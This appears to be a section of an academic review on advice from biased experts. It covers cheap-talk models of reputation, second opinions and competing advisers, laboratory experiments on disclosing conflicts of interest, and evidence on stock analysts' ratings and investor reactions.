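A receiver can judge past advice only if she finds out what the right advice would have been. Morris's official always does, but investors may never learn what a stock was worth, and the prices they use to judge an analyst may reflect his own recommendations. Rüdiger and Vigier (2019), in *Learning about analysts*, found that an incompetent analyst can then sometimes hide his incompetence forever, provided he has enough information about the stock and no trader knows too much about him. Their analysts differ in ability, not bias, but a biased analyst's record would be hard to judge for the same reason.

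Advice can also affect whether anyone can check it. If an adviser talks an investor out of funding a company, and the company never starts, the investor cannot find out whether it would have succeeded. Camara studied experts whose advice can affect how much their audience later learns, and found that a better initial reputation can make an expert less credible.

Better records would help. Morris points out that concern for his reputation could keep an expert honest if he could prove afterwards what signal he had received, because the official could then tell an honest mistake from a lie. Honesty would also be possible if the expert had perfect information and cared enough about the future, because the official could treat any wrong report as proof of bias.

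The adviser must also expect to be needed again. At the last decision in Morris's model, a misaligned expert says "for" regardless of what he knows. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents working for two rival intelligence agencies, finds that trust unravels as the end of the relationship approaches. But a longer relationship does not necessarily solve the problem of political correctness. Morris shows that even a very patient aligned adviser may misreport in a relationship without a fixed end, because he loses little by lying once compared with what he gains by being believed sooner.

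Finally, the adviser's bias has to be reasonably stable. An analyst's record is a weaker guide to his next rating if his employer has just begun to arrange share issues for the company he rates. Suppose the official's expert has a 20% chance of changing employer between the two decisions, and that after a change he is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, whatever he was before. If he says "against", her trust in him now rises to 90% instead of 100%. If he says "for" and is wrong, it is 26% instead of 20%. She learns less from his record, but an aligned expert is almost as tempted to misreport as before. The point at which he stops being honest rises only from about 12 to about 13.

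## Choosing among several advisers of unknown motive

A patient with a new illness may know nothing about her doctor's past advice, so his concern for his reputation may not protect her. But she can ask him about his leanings before he examines her, and she can consult other doctors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that asking a single doctor does not reliably reveal his bias, but that asking two doctors who are competing to treat her can reveal theirs.

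### Why a single adviser hides a large bias

Suppose the doctor's upward bias is either 1/6 or 1/5. If the patient knew which, the doctor could use at most two informative messages, "mild" and "serious". When the doctor says which bias he has, the patient can respond either by listening to these two messages or by ignoring all his later advice. The table shows the expected loss for a doctor with each bias if he reports it honestly and if he lies about it.

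| If he claims 1/6 | If he claims 1/5 | Bias 1/6, honest | Bias 1/6, lying | Bias 1/5, honest | Bias 1/5, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She listens | She listens | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| She ignores him | She listens | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.101 | 0.123 |
| She listens | She ignores him | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.123 | 0.088 |

Both doctors are honest only if neither can reduce his loss by lying. The more biased doctor gains by lying in the first row and gains even more in the third. In the second row, the less biased doctor gains by lying.

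Finer rewards fail too. A doctor who lies about his bias could then choose his words exactly as the other kind of doctor would. His loss would be the patient's loss plus the square of his own bias, so both kinds of doctor would prefer whichever claim about bias led to the smaller loss for her. To keep both honest, she would have to make the two claims equally attractive. But a liar can do slightly better than copy the other kind, because he can switch from "mild" to "serious" at the point that suits his own bias. Both kinds would therefore lie if the two claims were equally attractive to a doctor who only copied.

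If she allows n messages after a claim of the smaller bias and m after a claim of the larger one, the two doctors' gains from lying add up to

(b_h − b_l)²(2 − 1/n − 1/m),

where b_h and b_l are the larger and smaller bias. This is positive unless she ignores the doctor whatever he claims, so at least one of them always gains by lying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that it doesn't help if she chooses at random how closely to listen.

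### Two doctors competing for one patient

With two doctors, the patient can also use hiring as a reward. Suppose the biases are again 1/6 and 1/5, and a doctor she turns away loses 0.123, the same amount the more biased doctor would lose if she hired him but ignored his advice. If the two doctors claim the same bias, she picks one at random and listens to him. If their claims differ, she hires the one who claims the smaller bias but ignores his advice.

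Both kinds of doctor are then honest if the chance that a doctor has the larger bias is between 61% and 81%. A doctor now wants to make the same claim as his rival, because she listens only when they agree. When large biases are common, a doctor who has one expects his rival to admit to one too. The less biased doctor still claims the smaller bias, partly because he would rather get the job and have her ignore him than not get it.

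But this honesty leaves the patient worse off. If 70% of doctors have the larger bias, the two claims differ 42% of the time, and she then learns nothing about her illness. Her average loss is 0.069, compared with 0.057 if she picked a doctor at random and never asked about his bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore look for a better arrangement, in which she listens to whichever doctor she hires as closely as his bias allows. In their example, the biases are 0.072 and 0.2, and losing the job hurts the more biased doctor by 0.17 more than it hurts the less biased one. When the doctors claim different biases, a public lottery gives the job to the more biased one 65% of the time. Without the lottery, she would always choose the less biased doctor, and then nobody would admit to the larger bias. Because admitting it makes her discount a doctor's advice more, it has to improve his chance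 of getting the job.

They report that when between 6.8% and 9.2% of doctors have the larger bias, this arrangement is better for her than any equilibrium without claims about bias. The table shows her losses when the share is 8%.

| Arrangement | Patient's loss |
|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure, she hires the less biased doctor | 0.0233 |
| Mandatory disclosure, she hires a doctor at random | 0.0261 |
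| No claims about bias, three messages | 0.0261 |
| Honest claims and the lottery | 0.0269 |
| No claims about bias, two messages | 0.0281 |

The lottery beats the two-message equilibrium, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues overlook the three-message equilibrium. Their condition for ruling out a third message holds only when more than 11.8% of doctors have the larger bias. At 8%, as in their example, the less biased doctor can use all three messages while the more biased one uses only the upper two, and the patient does slightly better than with the lottery. The example shows that competition can make doctors admit their biases, but not that the patient benefits.

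The patient in this model cannot check what the doctors say about themselves. The judge in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) has some information of her own, and she chooses between an expert and a quack who both want to be chosen. In one equilibrium, the expert is honest and the judge favours the more extreme statement. The judge is unsure about the advisers' competence rather than their bias, but the result suggests that competition works better when the person choosing already knows something about the matter.

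### Asking for a second opinion

The patient could instead hear one doctor's advice and then decide whether to see another. Thordal-Le Quement models this kind of search for advice, with online product reviews as one example. Every adviser knows the state and is either aligned or wants the highest possible action. The receiver consults one adviser at a time and cannot commit in advance to stop. An adviser does not know whether the receiver has already consulted someone else.

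With only one doctor, the patient is in the same position as the investor facing the stock promoter. If 90% of doctors are aligned, an aligned doctor can report the exact severity up to 0.76, and the patient loses 0.019. A biased doctor only says "serious", so the patient would like a second opinion when she hears it. If she can see a second doctor at no cost, a biased doctor who calls a mild illness "serious" risks exposure. He can avoid this by naming a severity just below 0.76, because she will then think he is aligned and stop searching. Since biased doctors can do this, exact reports are no longer credible.

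Even three messages are too many. She would respond to "mild", "moderate" and "serious" with treatment of about 0.16, 0.49 and 0.82. If a biased doctor says "serious" about a mild illness, there is only an 18% chance that no aligned doctor contradicts him, so he can expect treatment of about 0.28. If he says "moderate", he gets 0.49 for certain. He prefers to risk saying "serious" only when there are two messages, because his alternative is then "mild".

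With two advisers, two messages are always possible, but in general the number of messages cannot exceed 2/β, where β is the probability that an adviser is aligned. The table compares a patient who can see only one doctor with a patient who can get a second opinion for free.

| Doctors who are aligned | Loss with one doctor | Messages with two doctors | Loss with two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.057 | 4 | 0.039 |
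| 66% | 0.045 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 67% | 0.044 | 2 | 0.033 |
| 90% | 0.019 | 2 | 0.022 |
| 98% | 0.005 | 2 | 0.021 |

A second doctor helps the patient when bias is common but hurts her when more than about 87% of doctors are aligned. At 90%, no number of additional doctors would make up for the harm, because her loss cannot fall below 0.021 with two messages.

A larger share of aligned doctors can also make the patient worse off. When the share rises from 66% to 67%, biased doctors start imitating aligned ones for fear of exposure, and the third message disappears. Her loss rises by a quarter and does not return to its earlier level until about 79% of doctors are aligned.

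Lower fees can hurt her in the same way, because a high enough fee would keep her from seeking a second opinion and so restore the exact reports. But she would also have to pay that fee for the first opinion. In this example, the high fee benefits her overall only if more than about 99.5% of doctors are aligned, so this effect seems much less important in practice than the other two.

All three effects depend on every doctor using the same messages. If the patient ignored the second doctor, she could do as well as she would with only one. Thordal-Le Quement replies that nobody would pay an adviser whom everyone ignores, and that a second doctor could say something credible enough to make her listen. He concedes that a standard test of such statements would also rule out the equilibria in his own model.

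### Changing how she consults them

She can avoid the problem by committing to hear both doctors whatever the first one says. A biased doctor then can't prevent the second opinion, so he has no reason to imitate an aligned one, and exact reports become possible again. If 90% of doctors are aligned, her loss falls from 0.022 to about 0.003. But she always pays for two opinions. Thordal-Le Quement found that when between half and two thirds of advisers are aligned, consulting them one at a time is better if each consultation costs at least 0.015.

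When the receiver consults advisers one at a time, the order matters. Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura (2025), in *Sequential Cheap Talk Consultation and the Optimal Ordering of Experts*, ask how a website should order reviews from people who differ in how likely they are to be unbiased. They find that a random order is best. A biased reviewer who knows he comes first has the most to fear from later reviews, so he has the strongest reason to imitate an honest one. With two reviewers who are each 50% likely to be aligned, a fixed order allows three messages and a random order allows four, though the reader's loss falls only from 0.040 to 0.039.

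For the same reason, telling readers how reliable each reviewer is does not help. They would start with the most reliable one, and the order would become predictable. Unlike mandatory disclosure, this would tell readers only the odds that a reviewer is biased. Removing the reviewers most likely to be biased can help or hurt.

If the patient's first doctor is 90% likely to be aligned, adding a second who is equally likely to be aligned raises her loss from 0.019 to 0.022. Adding one who is only 10% likely to be aligned lowers it from 0.019 to 0.018. This second doctor rarely exposes a biased colleague, so the first has little reason to disguise a bias with a moderate message, and up to eleven messages are possible. The patient still learns something from the second doctor on the rare occasions when he is honest and the first is not.

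### Advisers who know only part of the truth

A second opinion is more obviously useful when each adviser has only part of the relevant information. But Karakoç found that one expert can still be better than two if the decision maker is worried enough about extreme bias.

*On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (Battaggion and Karakoç, 2022) uses a similar model that helps explain why. Each expert sees a sign that is either high or low, and the chance of a high sign equals the state. A moderately biased expert reports his sign honestly if his bias is small enough, while an extremely biased one always says "high". A moderate expert with a low sign is honest because a lie would push the decision maker's action too far above what he wants. Lying is therefore safer for him when she reacts less to his message.

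Suppose each expert is equally likely to be moderate or extreme. If the receiver consults one expert, she chooses 0.33 after hearing "low" and 0.56 after hearing "high", and a moderate expert is honest if his bias is below 0.111. If she consults two experts with independent information, a lie sometimes moves her action by only 0.125, and both moderate experts are honest only if their bias is below 0.105. When the bias is between 0.105 and 0.111, she can therefore learn from one expert but cannot rely on two. This range is narrow in this example, and below 0.105 the second expert gives her useful information.

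Battaggion and Karakoç also found that experts whose information is strongly correlated can be more useful than independent ones when extreme bias is likely. If two doctors rely on the same test and one says "low" while the other says "high", the patient has reason to suspect the second of extreme bias. If their tests were independent, the disagreement could easily be honest.

### Second opinions in experiments

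In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) tested whether people make better decisions when they hear from two advisers in sequence. They varied the number of advisers, the size of the biases and whether the two advisers were biased in the same direction. Decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, even when the advisers had opposing interests.

One reason may be that a single adviser already told decision makers more than theory predicts. Advisers exaggerated in a simple way, which decision makers recognised and corrected for. The decision makers appear to have known the biases, which the experimenters set, so we can learn little from the experiment about a patient who does not know which way her doctors are biased.

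*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an earlier experiment that did keep the advisers' preferences private. Two advisers spoke at the same time to a decision maker. The experiment tested a theory by Minozzi (2011) in which rival political elites "jam" each other's messages, so that the public cannot tell who is being truthful. The theory predicted the advisers' behaviour poorly. They exaggerated consistently and at first conveyed more information than predicted, but the exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down.

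Decision makers in the later experiment could tell how much to subtract from the advice, which may be why communication survived only there. But the advisers in that experiment also spoke in sequence instead of simultaneously, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of hiding the bias.

*Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, by Sah and Loewenstein, reports four experiments on how the first adviser reacts to the availability of a second opinion. Advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available, especially when they knew it would be poor. They gave less biased advice when the second opinion was good and easy to get. This result fits Thordal-Le Quement's model, in which the threat of exposure makes a biased adviser more moderate. In the model, however, his moderation can hurt the receiver, because she can no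 longer be sure that a moderate recommendation is honest.

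## Paid advisers in the laboratory, with and without disclosure

The models so far assume that people draw the right conclusions from what they know about an adviser. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption because the experimenter controls how each adviser is paid and whether the person receiving the advice finds out. In the best-known experiment, disclosure made the advice more biased and left its recipients worse off, but partly for reasons that are not in the models.

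### The coin-jar experiment

In 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of jars of coins. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes it in detail. The participants, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, acted as either advisers or estimators. The six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. An adviser could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. He wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter passed it to a randomly chosen estimator. The estimator did not know the range and saw the jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away.

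An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value. Her pay fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, and she earned nothing if off by more than $5. In the group without a conflict of interest, advisers earned money on the same scale, and estimators knew this. In the other two groups, an adviser earned more the further his estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 if she guessed more than $5 too high. In one of these groups, estimators saw a disclosure in large bold type under the suggestion, stating that the adviser's pay depended on how high their guess was. In the other, estimators learned nothing about the adviser's pay. At the end, each participant received a base payment and the earnings from one randomly chosen round.

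Advisers also wrote down their own best guess, with a bonus for accuracy, which makes it possible to measure how much they exaggerated.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
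| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 to $7.10 above their own guesses. Estimators discounted the advice more, but not enough. Their guesses averaged $3.35 below the suggestions when the conflict was hidden and $6.02 below when it was disclosed, so they took off about $2.70 more, while advisers had added $4.00. With disclosure, estimators earned about a fifth less and advisers about a quarter more.

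The increases in the advisers' exaggeration and the estimators' errors were statistically significant. The changes in earnings were not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers).

The results are harder to interpret because almost everybody underestimated the jars. The average jar held $18.16, almost exactly the average guess under disclosure, so the larger errors under disclosure came from individual guesses that were further off in both directions. When the conflict was hidden, it barely reduced estimators' earnings, because the advisers' exaggeration offset the estimators' tendency to guess too low. Cain therefore recalculated the earnings as if each jar had held what advisers without a conflict thought it held. On that measure, disclosure reduced estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42, a significant difference.

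A second experiment used a task that people were better at. Its 261 participants estimated what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for, and each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, and discounting usually brought them closer to the actual price. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators who received disclosure still earned less than those whose advisers had a hidden conflict.

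### Why advisers exaggerated more and estimators corrected too little

An adviser who expects the estimator to discount his suggestion may raise it to compensate, which Loewenstein and colleagues call strategic exaggeration. In a follow-up study, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they thought an obvious exaggeration would be ignored.

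Disclosure may also ease an adviser's conscience, because he may feel that misleading the estimator is fair once she has been warned. This effect, known as moral licensing, could make him exaggerate more even if he expected her to ignore the warning. In another follow-up study, participants judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

Neither reaction would hurt an estimator who knew how much advisers exaggerated, since she could subtract the right amount. Estimators seem to have discounted too little, perhaps because people find it hard to disregard a number they have seen. Cain reports an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The figure strongly affected their answers. Telling them that it came from someone who wanted them to guess too high, or too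 low, made no significant difference.

In the cheap-talk models, receivers discount correctly, and disclosure can hurt them only by making the advice vaguer. The average guess in the coin-jar experiment can help show whether disclosure hurt estimators in this way or because they discounted too little. Estimators who knew about their adviser's conflict guessed 28% higher on average than those whose advisers had no conflict. If they had corrected properly for the conflict, their average guess would have been no higher.

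Correct reasoning might still explain some of the loss. A conflicted adviser never lost money from a higher guess, so he was in much the same position as the analyst who promotes every stock. An estimator who knew this and assumed her adviser cared only about money should have ignored him and relied on her own brief look at the jar. Her guess would have been less accurate than one based on moderately exaggerated advice. Cain expected guesses to become more scattered for this reason, and they did, though the increase was not statistically significant.

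When the conflict was hidden, the estimators also knew less than receivers in the models, who at least know how common each bias is. The estimators knew nothing about how their advisers earned money, and many may not have considered that there could be a conflict.

If disclosure does harm because people discount advice too little, teaching them to discount more should help, but it would not help the patient in the doctor's case, who already discounts correctly. There is little evidence that people learn quickly, since estimators in the coin-jar experiment did no better in the last three rounds, when they found out the true values. Loewenstein and colleagues mention an experiment by Koch and Schmidt that suggests many rounds of feedback may help, but few people buy a house or choose a surgeon that often.

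### Pressure to follow advice one distrusts

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found another problem with disclosure, which arises even when the adviser knows nothing that the other person doesn't. They asked members of the public, called choosers, to pick lottery A or B after hearing a stranger's recommendation. In the first five of six experiments, both people could see all the prizes. In a pilot test for the first experiment, 98% of people preferred A, and the average valuations were about $30 for A and $11 for B.

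An adviser with a conflict could play a lottery himself only if the chooser picked B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing on the advice form, while others were not allowed to mention it. Among advisers without a conflict, 93% recommended A. Among those with one, 77% recommended B when the conflict was hidden and 88% did when they had to disclose it, but the difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

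Disclosure had a much clearer effect on choosers. The table shows how many of them picked B when their adviser recommended it.

| Experiment | Pairs | Conflict hidden | Third party discloses secretly | Third party discloses, adviser knows | Adviser discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 53% | | | 81% |
| 2, larger prizes | 62 | 36% | | | 82% |
| 3 | 72 | | 52% | | 84% |
| 4 | 126 | | 47% | 72% | 92% |
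| 5, choice in private | 71 | 15% | | | 59% |
| 5, choice in front of adviser | 68 | 28% | | | 88% |

Choosers trusted the advice less when the adviser disclosed his conflict, but they were more likely to follow it. They also said they had a stronger wish to help him and felt more uncomfortable turning him down. Sah and colleagues call this a panhandler effect, because an adviser who says he will gain if the chooser picks B can sound as if he is asking her to pick it.

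Many of these choosers did not really want B. In the fifth experiment, some of them could change their minds after the adviser had left. Among those who had followed a recommendation to take B, 43% changed their minds if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, and none did if the adviser had hidden it.

In the fourth experiment, the group whose advisers knew about the third party's disclosure comes closest to mandatory disclosure in the models. In that group, 72% of choosers followed the bad advice. The experiment had no group with a hidden conflict, so it is unclear how much of this was due to disclosure, but 53% of choosers in the first experiment followed the bad advice when the conflict was hidden. A rule that required a third party to inform the client and let her decide in private would probably avoid much of the pressure to follow the advice.

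Sah (2023) reports in *The paradox of disclosure* that the effect persisted in the sixth experiment, in which advisers knew more than choosers. Sah also describes a field experiment on a ferry, in which a man offered more than 250 passengers a choice of $5 or a lottery ticket, worth less on average, for completing a survey. The ticket was chosen by 8% of passengers when he made no recommendation, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it.

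Some people may comply because they worry that refusing could offend the adviser by suggesting that they think he is biased. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that this worry persists whether the disclosure is voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict is large or small. Like the panhandler effect, the worry is weaker when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict.

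These findings do not contradict the cheap-talk models, because those models assume that the receiver cares only about choosing the right action. In the experiments she also cares about the adviser's earnings or feelings, and she learns from the disclosure which choice would please him. The amounts at stake were small, though the effect was no weaker when the top prize was a $50 voucher. A patient deciding whether to have an operation would presumably be less willing to do her doctor a favour.

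### When disclosure makes no difference, or helps

Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, looked for both reasons advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. When asked how decision makers would react, few advisers expected disclosure to make much difference. Advisers also did not think deception was more acceptable after disclosure. With neither reason present, deceptive advice and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it. The harm from disclosure in the coin-jar experiment may therefore depend on what advisers expect and how they see their duties, both of which could vary between professions.

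In all these experiments, the adviser had no way to avoid the conflict of interest, but many real advisers do. A doctor can refuse a drug company's gifts, and a financial adviser can charge a flat fee. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether being able to avoid the conflict changes the effect of disclosure.

The advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew exactly how many were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they estimated the number to within 10. In the first experiment, which had 97 pairs, every adviser had a conflict of interest because he earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Disclosure again backfired. Advisers overstated the number by 92 on average when they had to disclose their pay and by 29 when they did not. The share of accurate estimates fell from 27% to 13%, although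 the drop was only marginally significant.

In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers chose between earning $10 if the estimate was at least 100 too high and earning $5 if it was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they knew that the other person would see their choice, 33% did. The share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%, and the average earnings of the people receiving advice rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

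The improvement came from advisers who avoided the conflict. Those who accepted it gave biased advice under both rules, and the bias did not differ significantly between the rules. Those who refused it earned less on average than those who accepted, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing.

The models in the earlier sections leave out this benefit because they treat the mix of biases as fixed. The example of honest and dishonest stock analysts gives an idea of how large it can be. If 63% of analysts are promoters and the investor cannot identify them, she loses about 0.065. Disclosure would reduce this loss to 0.053 if the share of promoters stayed the same, and to 0.028 if the share also fell to 33%. In the second case, about two thirds of the gain would come from having fewer promoters.

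A third experiment, with 248 pairs, added voluntary disclosure. An adviser could choose whether to reveal how he earned his money but could not misstate it, and the other person learned if he chose not to reveal it.

| Rule | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 39% | 30% |
| Mandatory disclosure | 16% | 51% |
| Voluntary disclosure | 24% | 52% |

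Every adviser who turned down the conflict of interest chose to say so. The theory of verifiable information predicts that silence then reveals a conflict, and people did trust silent advisers less. But 45% of the advisers with a conflict stayed silent. More surprisingly, the other 55% disclosed it, mostly for ethical reasons. Voluntary disclosure may work less well outside the laboratory, where nobody points out that an adviser has said nothing about his interests.

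*Biased advice* reports that disclosure improved people's performance when they could also turn to an unbiased adviser. Disclosure could hurt them when the adviser had a conflict of interest but gave unbiased advice, because they might then discount good advice. This second case may be common. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, note that many practitioners think advisers with a conflict more typically give honest, high-quality advice.

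### Experiments in which the bias is private

In most of these experiments, people either knew about the conflict of interest or had no reason to suspect one. Fewer experiments made the bias private, as it is in the models.

One of them is Chung and Harbaugh's game between a salesperson and a customer. Suppose the salesperson has two products, each equally likely to be the right one for the customer, and only he knows which one is. The right product is worth 1 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. After hearing his advice, she learns the value of an outside option, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and she can take it instead of buying. The probability that she buys therefore equals the probability she assigns to his recommendation being right.

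If the salesperson earns the same commission on both products, he tells the truth. If the customer knows that his commission on product A is 50% higher than on product B, then in equilibrium he always recommends A when it is right for her, and also half of the time when it is wrong. She always buys B when he recommends it, but buys A only two thirds of the time when he recommends it, so he expects to earn the same from either recommendation.

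Now suppose that a quarter of salespeople earn a higher commission on A, and the customer cannot tell which ones. In the informative equilibrium, these biased salespeople always recommend A. Because the customer is suspicious of A recommendations, salespeople with equal commissions recommend B in a third of the cases where A is right. This is like the political correctness effect in Morris's model, except that the reward is an immediate sale. Recommendations are right 75% of the time, compared with 94% if customers always knew the commissions. Disclosure helps because biased salespeople lie less and unbiased ones have no reason to lie.

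When customers in the experiment were unsure about the commissions, both biased and unbiased salespeople behaved as predicted. The unbiased ones tended to recommend the product that a biased salesperson would not push. Customers did not seem to discount those recommendations enough, perhaps because they did not realise that an unbiased salesperson might do this.

When customers knew that an adviser earned a higher commission on one option, they discounted the recommendation slightly more than was best for them, whereas estimators in the coin-jar experiment discounted the advice too little. This may be because deciding whether to believe a recommendation is easier than working out how many dollars to subtract from an estimate. Chung and Harbaugh also found that most participants were somewhat reluctant to lie, which the simplest cheap-talk models leave out.

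*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studies an adviser who may be biased in either direction. A hidden pot is either blue or red. In each period, the adviser draws balls that match the pot's colour 60% of the time, then recommends a colour to a guesser. He may want her to guess correctly, or he may want her to guess one particular colour whatever the truth. Biases towards blue and red are equally likely. Because the pot stays the same throughout, an honest adviser may need to change his recommendation as he sees more balls.

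If the guesser has no information of her own, she should follow every recommendation. Her suspicions in the two directions cancel out, as they do for the patient whose doctor is equally likely to lean either way, and a recommendation that might be biased is still better than none. In the experiment, guessers followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow an adviser who had changed his recommendation or who had repeated the same one for many periods. They apparently took changing as a sign of ignorance and repetition as a sign of bias.

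This weakens the case for keeping the direction of a bias private, since the benefits were calculated by assuming that the receiver makes full use of the advice. But most guessers kept listening, and communication broke down less than in Minozzi and Woon's experiment with two rival advisers.

Kamijo and colleagues also tested a prediction that guessers could do worse if they had information of their own, because they would reject more advice. They found no sign of this. Guessers who could draw a ball themselves were right as often as those who could not, and their own information helped them reject wrong advice. Guessers were more willing to follow an automated adviser than a human one.

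*Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) studies an honest adviser who knows that people may not trust him. In the experiment, one of three pots in a row contains a seed, with a probability of 45% for pot 1, 35% for pot 2 and 20% for pot 3. The receiver earns $16 if the sprinkler at the seed's pot comes on, $13 if the sprinkler that comes on is one pot away and $10 if it is two away. Sprinkler 1 comes on unless she accepts a recommendation to switch to another.

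The recommendation has a one in three chance of coming from an aligned sender, who knows where the seed is and earns the same as the receiver. Otherwise it comes from a computer that always recommends sprinkler 3. Even if aligned senders always told the truth, the receiver would earn about $12.59 on average by accepting a recommendation of sprinkler 3 and $13.41 by refusing it, so she should refuse. When the seed is in pot 3, an aligned sender should therefore recommend sprinkler 2, which the receiver will accept. They then earn $13 each instead of $10.

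Receivers mostly behaved as predicted, but senders did not. In an average round, 70% of receivers accepted sprinkler 2 and refused sprinkler 3. In the first of 20 rounds, only 21% of the 67 senders used the best strategy, while 63% always told the truth. By the last round, still only 45% used the best strategy, even though senders had learned after every round how their receiver would have responded.

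Senders in Ballyk's experiment seem to have understood receivers' suspicions but not thought about them when deciding what to say. When senders could choose a separate set of recommendations for each way a receiver might respond, 78% chose the best one for a receiver who would refuse sprinkler 3. In a second treatment with 65 senders, just asking them from time to time to predict what receivers would do made them considerably more likely to choose well, and most predicted correctly. Ballyk found that the senders' main problem was neither a dislike of lying nor a belief that receivers were gullible.

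Disclosure would remove the need for such careful thinking. If the receiver knew the sender was aligned, he could tell her the truth about pot 3 and they would both earn $16.

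## Stock ratings and doctors' payments under disclosure rules

Experimenters can introduce disclosure in the laboratory and keep everything else the same, but regulators usually change several rules at once, and the people they want to protect may never read the disclosures. Both problems arise with the 2002 American rules for stock analysts and with the American law that makes drug companies' payments to doctors public.

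### How rarely analysts said "sell"

Around 2000, analysts had reasons besides the hope of banking fees to give favourable ratings. Any investor can act on a "buy", but a "sell" mostly matters to people who already own the shares, so "buy" ratings bring in more trading commissions. Company managers also complained about low ratings and sometimes stopped talking to the analysts who gave them. *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists ways in which investigators said the banking side of large firms influenced their research. Bankers evaluated analysts, which affected the analysts' pay, and implicitly promised potential clients favourable research.

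Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, examined 121,130 stock recommendations from late 1993 to 2002. Only 4.58% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 for "strong sell" to 5 for "strong buy", unaffiliated analysts' ratings averaged 3.76. Affiliated analysts, whose employers had recently underwritten the company's securities or soon would, averaged about 4.0 and issued fewer than 250 negative ratings in the whole period. Analysts whose employers had underwritten the company's shares issued 154 of these, including 69 in 2002, when regulators were already investigating.

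An investor who followed affiliated analysts' ratings literally, buying on every "buy" or "strong buy" and selling on every "sell" or "strong sell", would have earned 17.8% less than the market over the following year. With unaffiliated analysts, the shortfall was 4.5%. Companies that have just issued shares tend to do poorly anyway, so Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked at recent issuers separately. Following affiliated analysts' ratings of these companies earned 11.5% in a year, while buying shares in all of them earned 15.8%.

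### How large and small investors reacted

Blanes i Vidal's price data suggested that the market as a whole discounted optimistic forecasts by about the right amount, but could not show whether small investors did. Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated individual investors from institutions by the size of their trades on the New York Stock Exchange. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions, and left out the rest. For each trade, they worked out whether the buyer or the seller had wanted it done immediately. They then measured whether each group was unusually eager to buy or sell in the two trading days after a recommendation.

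| Rating from an unaffiliated analyst | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong buy" | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| "Buy" | No significant reaction | Bought |
| "Hold" | Sold | No significant reaction |
| "Sell" or "strong sell" | Sold | Sold |

Large investors in effect moved every rating down by one step, while small investors took ratings at face value. Large investors reacted even less favourably to a "buy" or "strong buy" from an affiliated analyst, but small investors did not adjust for affiliation.

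If small investors did not know which analysts were affiliated, disclosure could tell them, but their ignorance would not explain why they failed to sell on a "hold". An investor who cannot tell the two kinds of analyst apart should still discount every rating somewhat, like the investor in Morgan and Stocken's model. Information about underwriters was also easy to find on popular financial websites. Some brokerages never underwrote anything, so their independence was easy to see. Their analysts gave the least inflated ratings, yet small investors showed no unusual buying or selling in response to them.

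The size of a trade is an imperfect guide to who made it, and large investors may have reacted less to "buy" ratings partly because they already had other information. Still, the pattern held under several cutoffs for what counted as a small trade. Large trades also earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year more than small ones after a recommendation.

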